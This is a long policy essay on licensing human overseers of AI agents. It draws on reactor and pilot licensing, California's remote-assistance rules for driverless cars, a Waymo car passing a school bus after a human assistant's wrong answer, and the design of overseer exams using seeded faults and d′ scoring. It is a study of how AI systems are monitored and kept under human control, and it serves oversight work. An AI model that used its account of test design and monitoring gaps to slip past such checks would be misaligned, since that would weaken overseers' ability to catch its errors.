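Supporters of an overseer licence can fairly say that medical and law licences were not designed for checking automated work. Most of today's doctors and lawyers were taught to do the work themselves, and their licensing exams did not test whether they could find errors in plausible AI output. Physicians' exam scores predict patient outcomes, so an exam in checking might predict who checks well.

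Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that people who use AI must train for its failures as well as its normal use. Hospitals would run simulations in which a diagnostic system gives false or biased answers. Htin compares this to US railway rules, which require training on the limits of automated train control so that staff do not rely on it too much. Training for failures has the best record against automation bias, but neither a medical nor a law licence guarantees that its holder has had it.

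Licensing would help most where errors are hard to see. In the British immigration case, the lawyer misrepresented four real judgments and cited one that did not exist. Software can find the invented judgment, but recognising that a real one does not support the argument takes legal training and practice at reading AI output sceptically. A therapist interpreting an AI's screening result would need similar practice.

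More training would not have changed much at Cigna, where even a well-trained checker would have had only 1.2 seconds per claim. Most lawyers who cite invented cases also already know how to look up a case. A licence could address these failures only through rules on conduct, such as a maximum number of approvals an hour. An inspector could have enforced such a rule at Cigna using the company's own scorecards. But a legislature could impose the same limit directly on the insurer, without creating a new licence.

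### Overseers who take the blame

Htin calls the human overseer a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame when a system fails. A related term is "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the rest. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

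The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had given a person the job of watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to be bad at. Social workers who use software to predict risks to children can be blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Overseers do not always take the blame for the company. Cigna's patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the letters. Lawyers who file invented cases mostly deserve their sanctions, because they chose to use the tool and could have checked its output. Blaming an overseer is fair when they had the time and information to catch the error and the power to stop it.

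A licensed overseer would have more to lose from being blamed. Licensing could also give the company a more convincing excuse, because a qualified professional had approved the action. Companies already have reasons to keep a human nominally involved. Wilson and colleagues point out that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, and that this gave companies an incentive to claim that one did.

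A licence might also help overseers refuse to approve work they haven't checked. A clerk who could lose a licence for approving payments unread can give an impatient manager a stronger reason for refusing than unease alone. Medical licences do not seem to have had this effect at Cigna. Two of its former doctors thought the system unfair to patients, and one called it "very frustrating", but the batches kept going through. A former executive who helped conceive the process said Cigna's lawyers had approved it, which must have made refusal harder.

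Htin would put more of the burden on companies. A company that used an AI system would be negligent if it gave a person an oversight job without designing the job around what people can do. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer was negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised safety standard. Similarly, SB 903 would have made employers responsible for how a tool was deployed if they required staff to use it.

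A licensing law could include the same protection. When a clerk missed a forged invoice, the board would first ask the employer for the log of that afternoon's requests. If the log showed more requests than anyone could have checked, the board should have to drop the case against the clerk and refer the employer to a regulator that can fine it.

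## Operator licences for reactors, aircraft and driverless cars

Unlike doctors and lawyers, reactor operators and airline pilots must show that they can supervise a machine that almost always runs normally, and examiners watch what they do when it breaks. Their licences are the best existing models for a licence to oversee AI agents. Driverless cars are technologically closer to AI agents, and governments have already begun to decide who may oversee them.

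### How US reactor operators get and keep a licence

Apart from trainees under supervision, nobody may work the controls of a commercial US reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. For the large reactors now in service, Part 55 of the agency's regulations and its examination standards have long set out these steps:

1. The utility trains the candidate for one particular plant, which usually takes more than a year. The candidate must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room.
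2. A doctor examines the candidate. The utility certifies that the candidate has finished the training and that it needs another operator.
3. The candidate takes a written examination on reactor physics and on the plant's systems and procedures. It has 75 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%. Candidates for a senior licence, which lets them direct other operators, answer 25 more.
4. NRC examiners give an operating test. The candidate first carries out or explains individual tasks around the plant. Then a crew runs the simulator while the examiners introduce faulty instruments, broken equipment and a major accident, and grade each candidate.
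5. The licence lasts six years and covers only that plant. It ends early if the operator leaves the employer.
6. To stay on active duty, the operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. The operator also takes another operating test every year, and another written examination and a medical about every two years.

President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations in May 2025, so some of these details may change.

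Much of this would suit an overseer's licence. Operators practise on failures, which has worked better against automation bias than lectures have. They must also keep working regular shifts, and anyone who works too few must spend 40 hours on duty under supervision before returning.

Other rules make sure operators can use their training. The NRC sets a minimum number of licensed people for each shift and limits their working hours, generally to 72 in any seven days. The rules also give operators authority. In an emergency, a utility may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public, but a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve this first.

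An equivalent scheme for the accounts clerk would include practice on the employer's own payment agent and a yearly test with forged invoices hidden among real ones. It would also limit requests per hour and let the clerk freeze a payment. A bill that copied only the written examination would omit most of what makes the reactor licence attractive.

### How airlines recheck pilots

A pilot's credential is called a certificate in US law, but it is a licence in the sense used here because nobody may fly an airliner without one. Airline pilots also need a separate qualification for each type of jet they fly.

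Under the traditional rules in Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, a captain must have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months and had either another check or a simulator course in the past six months. For a first officer, the second pilot, the intervals are 24 and 12 months. Many large airlines use an approved alternative that lets them design their own cycle of training and testing based on crew performance data.

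During a proficiency check, the examiner might shut down an engine during takeoff or make the pilot abandon a landing at the last moment. A pilot who handles a manoeuvre badly may get more training on the spot and another attempt. If the pilot still can't do it, the airline cannot assign them to a flight until they pass.

Captains also fly an ordinary route once a year with a check pilot watching. This check shows how they behave on a normal working day, while simulators test what they can do in an emergency. An inspector could similarly review the accounts clerk's approvals from an ordinary afternoon, provided the clerk did not know in advance which afternoon.

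Regular tests can become predictable. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) reports an experiment with 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they were in training, but more slowly and less consistently when similar emergencies came as a surprise.

### Whether the licence itself made reactors and aircraft safer

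Flying and nuclear power are much safer than they were in the 1970s, but it is very hard to say how much of the improvement is due to licensing. As with surgeons, there is no unlicensed group for comparison.

Licensed operators were on duty during the worst accident at a US commercial reactor. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

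The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that candidates from the plant had scored above the national average in their licensing examinations, and that a candidate could fail the sections on emergency procedures and still pass if their overall average was high enough. Operators at an Ohio plant had made the same kind of mistake with a stuck valve 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island. A better examination might have helped, but so might a better indicator light for the valve or a one-page memo about the Ohio incident.

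The industry and the NRC then made many changes at once. Plants got simulators that copied their own control rooms, and emergency procedures that operators could follow based on symptoms, without first working out the cause. Utilities began sharing incident reports systematically, and the NRC made the licensing examination harder. Unplanned shutdowns became far rarer in the following decades, but nobody can separate the effect of the harder examination from the effects of the other changes.

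British and French regulators do not license individual reactor operators as the NRC does. The company that runs the plant decides who is fit to work the controls, and the regulator inspects how the company decides. The comparison is rough, but both countries have run large numbers of reactors this way for decades, so a personal licence from the state does not seem essential.

Serious accidents are too rare to show which system is safer. A country that ran 50 reactors for 40 years without a core melting would have accumulated 2,000 reactor-years. After n reactor-years without an accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n per reactor-year, which here is one accident every 670 reactor-years. Two countries could both have accident-free records even if one country's reactors were several times more dangerous than the other's.

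The clearest recent change in aviation's entry requirements followed a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. The captain of a Colgan Air flight pulled the nose up in response to a stall warning, when he should have lowered it, and 50 people died. In 2010, Congress passed a law that generally requires first officers to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, with lower minimums for some military pilots and graduates. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. The hours requirement also doesn't address the captain's record of failing several flight tests before passing them on later attempts.

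The Pilot Source Study, an academic project on airline recruits, found that pilots hired by regional airlines after the rule took effect had more flying hours than earlier recruits but needed extra training more often. A pilot shortage may have forced airlines to take weaker candidates, so the finding does not show that the extra hours were harmful, but it also does not support using hours to measure readiness.

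The best argument for the licence is that it may keep the other safeguards in place. A utility that is short of money can't skip the simulator sessions, because its operators would lose their licences and it could not legally run the plant. However, a regulator could put the same pressure on the utility directly by making simulator training a condition of its permission to operate, as Britain does.

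### California's rules for remote drivers and assistants

People sometimes help driverless cars remotely, and California has rules about who may do so. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised the rules on 28 April 2026, and its *Order to Adopt* contains the text. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, whereas a remote assistant only advises the vehicle or sets it a new goal.

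The section of the rules on testing vehicles on public roads treats the two jobs quite differently:

| Requirement | Test driver in the car | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit from the DMV | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Held for the past three years | Held for the past three years | Valid now |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injuries, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction for ten years | The same | No standard |
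| Company training | The system's limits, and recovering from hazards on the road | Each type of driving task | Each type of request |

Under these rules, the remote assistant has the weakest credential of the three. The company must train and assess assistants on how the driving system works, when to pass a problem to someone else, and how to use the software. It may assign a request only to someone it has certified for that kind of request, but it decides for itself who qualifies. The state sets no examination or pass mark, and does not ask how often assistants give wrong answers.

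The only credential an assistant needs from a public authority is an ordinary driving licence. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV confirmed that a foreign licence counts as valid, so assistants may work abroad. The overview also says that companies must tell the DMV who their assistants are, but the regulations' section on assistants requires companies only to keep records of the assistants' names, licence numbers and certifications.

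The rules also cover assistants' working conditions less fully than remote drivers'. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it will assess and reduce fatigue, and remote drivers of heavy trucks have legal limits on their hours. Neither requirement appears in the section on assistants. That section does require the company to explain how it decides how many assistants to have available, but it sets no minimum.

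Certification for each type of request is the best idea in these rules. It is closer to a reactor licence, which covers one plant, than to a general certificate in AI oversight. An employer could already adopt it for the accounts clerk by having the payment system send changes of bank details only to clerks who had passed a test on spotting forged requests, and routine invoices to everyone else.

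### Markey's investigation and Waymo's answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run or develop driverless vehicles. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to say how often assistants help their vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was the only company with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driving licence.

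Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Roughly half of its assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Those in the Philippines must hold a licence that the Philippine transport authority recognises.

Seventy people for 3,000 cars is about 43 cars each, but assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They answer requests from the cars, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the problem before an assistant replies. Its cars make about 400,000 trips a week, or 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If one trip in ten led to a request that took 30 seconds to answer, each assistant would be busy for less than two minutes an hour. If every trip led to two such requests, each would be busy for 34 minutes. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer, because Markey failed to find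 out how often the cars request help. That number matters more than the ratio of people to cars.

Demand can also be far above average in the worst hours. The Assembly paper reports that during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. If each stop had needed two minutes of human attention, a team of 70 would have taken about 45 minutes to handle them all, even if it had no other work. Licensing the staff would not have shortened the delays. California has addressed the problem directly since July 2026 by requiring companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

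Markey's report argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because the rules of the road differ. The concern is reasonable, since a person who learned to drive in Manila may never have learned when Texas drivers must stop for a school bus. Waymo replies that it teaches overseas assistants the local road rules, tests them on each task they perform and retrains them every six months. Only staff in the US handle collisions and other complex emergencies. If that training works, it is probably better preparation than a US driving test that someone took at 16. Waymo could support its case by publishing error rates for each site.

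Waymo could also afford to comply with a stricter rule. If an assistant in the US costs $20 an hour more than one in the Philippines, moving 35 round-the-clock posts to the US would cost about $6.1 million a year, or roughly 30 cents a trip. That would not put driverless taxis out of business, so the usual worry that a licence will create a shortage is weaker here than for accounts clerks. The worry still matters somewhat, because Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same areas. If that figure is roughly right, a rule that kept many of its cars off the road could lead to more deaths.

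Other companies set their own requirements for the job. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that the driverless truck company Aurora requires its assistants to have a US licence and at least five years of driving history. They work 12-hour shifts. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says that its assistants do about seven and a half hours of active work per shift, and that it randomly audits the help they give. If an audit finds a gap in someone's knowledge, Tesla takes that person off duty for more coaching. This resembles, on a smaller scale, what the NRC requires of reactor operators, but no regulator checks the quality of Tesla's audits.

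Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to investigate. His office said in March that he was preparing a bill with standards for assistants' qualifications and location, for communication delays and for reporting.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended. An empty oncoming Waymo car stopped for the bus, as Texas law requires, and then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

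*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. It describes how an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" and a car with an automated driving system then drove past a school bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

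Markey's report raises the question of whether the assistant held a US driving licence. The assistant worked in Michigan and so probably did, but the NTSB's account does not mention a licence. The account also gives no probable cause, and the school bus cases were still under investigation in November 2026.

Even if the assistant turns out to have had no US licence, a lack of knowledge would be only one possible explanation for the wrong answer. The car's question was whether a bus had its signals on, and answering it required no knowledge of Texas law. The assistant may have had a poor view, answered too quickly, or become used to false alarms if most questions of this kind concern parked buses. According to Markey's report, a slow connection might have given the assistant an outdated picture. That seems unlikely unless something had gone wrong, because the typical delay for Waymo's US centres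 is 150 milliseconds and the bus was standing still. The most useful evidence would be the video the assistant saw, the time they took to answer, and how often other assistants get the same question wrong.

Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus. Their drivers presumably had licences, and some had a clear view of the flashing lights, so passing an ordinary driving test was evidently not enough to make them stop.

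Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case Waymo's did not. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It can't as easily reject a wrong answer about something its own system could not determine with confidence. Whatever their job title, overseers who answer such questions are the last safeguard.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo says that its assistants only give advice and that the car remains in charge.

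California's definitions give Koopman's argument some support. They count recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and they define a remote driver as someone who performs any part of that task in real time. On that reading, the assistant in Novi would have needed a state permit if the case had happened during a test in California. But the rules also define an assistant as someone who gives information to a vehicle that can't manage a situation, and the same act fits that definition equally well. Anyone drafting a licence for overseers of AI agents will also have to separate decisions from advice, because companies will have a reason to describe every decision as advice.

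Software probably caused many of the other school bus incidents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but drove on before its signals ended. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether that update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

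There may be simpler remedies than a licence. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered "No" 1% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. In practice, both would see the same poor picture, so the improvement would be smaller. The car could also wait until the bus moved off, which would usually take a minute or two and make drivers behind it impatient.

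Assistants also do work that needs more judgement. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. Training and a realistic exercise would probably help assistants more with an emergency like this than with a question about flashing lights.

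### Germany's technical supervisors and Britain's licensed operators

Germany requires much more of the individual than California does. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the autonomous system remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. A 2022 government ordinance required the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, as well as training from the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence.

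The German ordinance seems to treat expertise in building a machine as if it were skill at supervising one. An engineer may understand better why a sensor has failed, but a supervisor can see that a bus has its lights on without a degree in electrical engineering, and requiring one leaves fewer people to do the job. The equivalent for AI agents would be to require an accounts clerk to have a degree in computer science, when the skill that matters is recognising a forged invoice.

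A more promising part of the German law requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor sets. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a safe state. This makes the manufacturer responsible for limiting the damage a human error can do. The check would have helped in Austin only if the car had enough evidence of its own that the bus's signals were on. A payment system that blocks a transfer until someone has phoned the supplier works on the same principle.

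Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a business that runs journeys with no responsible driver on board will need an operator licence. It must be of good repute, have sound finances and be able to do the job competently. It will also have to ensure that somebody detects and responds to problems during a journey, but the Act creates no personal licence for the staff who do this. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and much depends on the detailed regulations.

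The British approach suits failures like the one in San Francisco, where the company decided how many people would answer the phone. A regulator can fine the operator or order it to change its practices, and the operator can't easily avoid responsibility by dismissing one assistant. But the regulator still needs to know whether the staff are competent, and a company with a good training manual may still train its staff badly. The regulator could ask for each operator's results on the same set of recorded scenes, including stopped school buses, without licensing individual employees.

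### What AI agents in offices and software have in common with these machines

The reactor licence depends on a machine that changes slowly. An operator can spend more than a year learning one control room because it will still be in use ten years later, but an AI agent that handles payments might be replaced before a course that long ended. Driverless cars are closer to office agents, since companies update their software regularly. A licence to oversee either would have to test general skills and leave the details of each version to short, frequent training from the employer.

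| | Reactor or airliner | Driverless car | Payment or programming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the system changes | Over years | With software updates | Within months |
| How overseers can practise on failures | A costly copy of the controls | Recorded road scenes | Past requests with seeded faults |
| Who usually suffers from a missed error | Passengers, crew and neighbours | Passengers and other road users | The employer, and sometimes its customers |
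| Whether someone may be trying to deceive the overseer | Rarely | Rarely | Often, in the case of payments |

Practice is much easier to arrange for people who oversee office agents. A flight simulator is expensive and needs a special building, but an overseer of a payment agent works at a screen, where planting faults costs almost nothing and a computer can score the result. The NRC's method of sending examiners to watch each candidate would be slow to copy for a large occupation. If 100,000 overseers each needed one examiner for one day a year, the authority would need about 450 examiners working 220 days each. An automated test could reach the same people with a small staff, though someone would have to keep writing new cases.

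Testing on new cases matters more for people who oversee payment agents than for reactor operators, because thieves can study the fraud controls. A stuck valve behaves the same way whether or not operators have trained for it. Once every licensed clerk knows to look for a change of bank details, criminals have a reason to try something else. Checks every six months, as in airlines, could therefore help more in payments than their record in aviation suggests, provided the examiners used recent frauds.

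Incident reporting would also transfer well to the oversight of AI agents. The crew at Three Mile Island could have learned from a near miss in Ohio, and the accounts clerk could learn from a fraud at another firm last week. But firms have reasons to hide such losses and rarely have a duty to report them. A government could require confidential reports of serious errors by AI agents and pass the lessons on to overseers, whether or not they held a licence.

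The harm that a missed error can do varies much more among AI agents than among reactors. An agent that controls part of an electricity grid could hurt thousands of people who never agreed to its use, and a grid operator can afford a long course and a simulator, so something close to the reactor scheme makes sense for that agent's overseer. Approving an agent's code changes to a small company's website does not justify such a scheme, even if the overseer has the same job title. A legislator who wants to borrow from reactors and aircraft would do better to list the dangerous systems and license their overseers than to license everyone who approves an agent's actions.

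## What an examination for overseers would have to test

A person can know that the EU's AI Act calls for a stop button and still not notice when to press it. To license someone to oversee a power grid's AI agent, examiners would therefore need to show candidates an agent's actions, some of them harmful, and record which ones they stop. This examination is harder to build than a quiz on the rules, mainly because it needs many harmful actions to distinguish skill from luck.

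### Checklists and practical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation's oversight meets the law. An auditor with a checklist asks whether overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice its errors and overrule it correctly.

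The checklist is cheap, but a firm can satisfy every item even if its overseers catch nothing. The empirical test needs people who know how to run experiments, and the firm may have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing only where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but a firm with good records and careless overseers would pass the checklist without being tested.

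Much of the practical advice on the AI Act is still closer to the checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the law's requirements into specific checks. It lists seven for human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take manual control and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. None of these seven checks tests whether overseers catch errors, although the paper recommends stress tests and simulated attacks for the AI system itself.

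DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment from August to October 2026. Its content could matter a great deal because a firm that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies may skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the response to a draft is positive, and deal with comments in the next version. If they do that here, any test of detection rates requested in the comments may have to wait for the second edition.

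An international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), reached the voting stage as a draft in November 2025. It is for all types of organisation, and the European draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A legislature that wants to license individuals would therefore probably still have to commission its own examination.

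### Building the test

For people who approve payments, the work could go as follows:

1. **Analyse the job.** Researchers sit with clerks and record what they look at, what they can stop and how long they have. Gaube and colleagues separate three conditions for successful monitoring: the information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. An examination can test the last two, but only the employer or the software company can supply missing information.
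2. **Collect real failures.** These come from agents' logs, incident reports and AI companies' own tests. Faults that an examiner invents at a desk may be easier to spot than real ones.
3. **Give each fault a sound twin.** Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe a set of airport X-ray images built this way. Experts put each of 64 bombs in eight bags of varying difficulty, and the set also included every bag without its bomb. In payments, a forged change of bank details would have a genuine twin that looked much the same. A candidate who rejected every change of details would then get the twins wrong.
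4. **Hide the faults in ordinary work.** Candidates use realistic software at a realistic pace, can phone a simulated supplier, and don't know how many faults there are. Some faults should come late, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start.
5. **Try it out.** People who already do the job take the test first. Examiners then remove most of the faults that everyone catches or everyone misses, since those cannot separate strong candidates from weak ones.

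When candidates miss faults, examiners should also show them those faults again, one at a time, to tell a lack of knowledge from a lack of attention.

US airport security has tried, without such a step, to find out why screeners miss things. In covert tests, undercover testers try to smuggle threat items past screeners. After each failed test, the tester has to decide whether the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill, or didn't treat a procedure as important. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes testers who always chose the same explanation once they had ruled out the other two.

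### Scoring detections and false alarms together

Psychologists often combine the detection rate and the false alarm rate in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Someone who catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Someone who stops actions at random scores 0, no matter how many they stop.

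| Overseer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| The first accounts clerk | 70% | 2% | 2.6 |
| The clerk's more suspicious colleague | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Someone who stops half of everything at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The suspicious colleague catches more frauds than the first clerk but is worse at telling them from good payments. The formula implies that the first clerk would catch about 96% of frauds if he or she became suspicious enough to stop 20% of good payments, as the colleague does. This calculation uses the standard assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve for both harmful and sound actions, with the same spread. Examiners would need to check that assumption.

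Some people are much more suspicious than others. Among the 333 screeners in one of Hofer and Schwaninger's studies, the share of bags stopped, out of those into which the system had not inserted a threat, ranged from 0% to 19%. A few of the stopped bags may have contained real prohibited items, but a ranking based only on detection rates would still have rewarded some screeners for stopping more bags.

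A high d′ doesn't show that someone is suspicious to the right degree. The examination therefore needs both a minimum d′ and a limit on false alarms, which should be looser for overseeing a power grid than for catching €50 duplicate invoices.

### How many faults the test needs

Suppose a test has n faults and a candidate has the same probability p of catching each one, independently of the others. If the pass mark is m, the candidate's chance of passing is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k from m to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults out of n.

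| Faults in the test | Pass mark | Chance of passing for someone who catches 60% | Chance of passing for someone who catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 96% |

Doubling the length of the test makes weak candidates less likely to pass and strong ones slightly more likely. Allowing retakes raises weak candidates' chances again. With three attempts, someone who catches 60% of faults has a 42% chance of passing the ten-fault test at least once and a 15% chance of passing the longer one.

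Examiners would have to plant harmful actions among the requests that candidates review, because waiting for an agent to produce enough real ones could take too long. If one real action in 1,000 is harmful, a candidate would have to review about 20,000 requests to see 20 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, that is 167 hours of work, and nobody would know about a harmful action that every reviewer had missed. Planting one in every 20 requests would cut the test to 400 requests, or three hours and 20 minutes.

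Even 20 faults give only a rough measurement. If a candidate scores a d′ of 1.9 on a test with 20 faults and 380 sound actions, the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.5. Such a test is precise enough to exclude someone who misses almost everything, but not to rank people of similar ability.

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. In the earlier example, clerks caught 70% of frauds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For these clerks, a test with n faults has a reliability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20/n), where 0.01 is the variance of their true detection rates and 0.20/n is the variance due to luck. With 20 faults, the reliability is 0.5, so half of the variation in scores is luck. A reliability of 0.8 requires 80 faults.

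### Inserted threat images at airports

Airports have years of experience with seeded faults. Many use threat image projection, which adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to that of a passenger's real bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 remark in *One year later* that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

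In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had one. On average, it took 125 images per person to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The usual advice is that 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but a test with consequences for the individual, such as losing a licence, should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

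By the same formula, a test with 20 of these images would have a reliability of only about 0.27. Reliability would probably be higher among applicants for an overseer's licence, because they would differ more from one another than screeners who have all been selected, trained and certified.

Screeners' scores on the inserted images did predict their performance in covert tests, which are closer to the real job. Screeners found the prohibited item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests. For someone who scored one standard deviation above average on the images, the odds of finding it were almost 50% higher, which means a detection rate of roughly 85%. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

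Inserted images were easier to detect than the items in covert tests, so a score of 90% on them does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real threats. Part of the reason may be that some images look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, examines this problem. In a separate 2022 study by the same lead author, which Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at an international airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A forged invoice planted to test an overseer would have the same flaw if it used an unusual typeface.

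Scores at the European airport rose over the four years, but this doesn't prove that the inserted images made screeners better. There was no comparison group working without the images, and the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year, so screeners may have come to recognise them. The rise also made the test less useful, because people with nearly perfect scores are hard to tell apart. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last.

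Airports have shown that seeded faults can measure who is good at detection, provided there are enough faults and they stay difficult. It is less certain that seeded faults also improve detection, but they could, by making threats less rare and giving people feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

### Candidates who know they are being tested

People pay more attention during an examination. In 2015, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, hired a contractor to repeat local staff's covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), and TSA officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping their own tests secret.

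GAO's auditors later learned how that could happen. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during a test. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often recognised the test bag because local officials used the same one every time. GAO also compared locally run tests with those run by headquarters teams over three six-month periods. In each period, the local tests had higher detection rates at passenger checkpoints, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable data.

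A further problem is that faults have to be much more common in an overseer's examination than at work, and people who expect more faults tend to stop more actions. Suppose a clerk catches 60% of faulty payments in the examination and wrongly stops 5% of sound ones, but is less suspicious at work and wrongly stops only 1%. If the clerk is still just as able to tell faulty payments from sound ones (a d′ of 1.9), the detection rate falls to 33%.

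For the same reason, d′ is probably a better guide to performance at work than the detection rate in the examination. But it can't predict whether someone will stop reading the requests altogether. To test that, an authority could give candidates a provisional licence and hide the faults among the requests they review during their first few weeks of supervised work. Candidates would know to expect a test but not which requests were part of it.

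### Different kinds of work and new models

Skill at spotting forged invoices may not help someone notice a command that would delete a database. Langer and colleagues point out that overseers' tasks differ greatly. Someone monitoring a driverless car may need to stay alert for hours, while someone overseeing an agent that ranks job applicants may need training in ethical reasoning.

The format of the test may have to change as well. A biased hiring agent can turn down hundreds of applicants without any one rejection looking wrong, so people taking the test would have to examine a whole batch of decisions. Examiners would also have to agree on what counts as a fault, which is difficult because no system can satisfy every definition of fairness.

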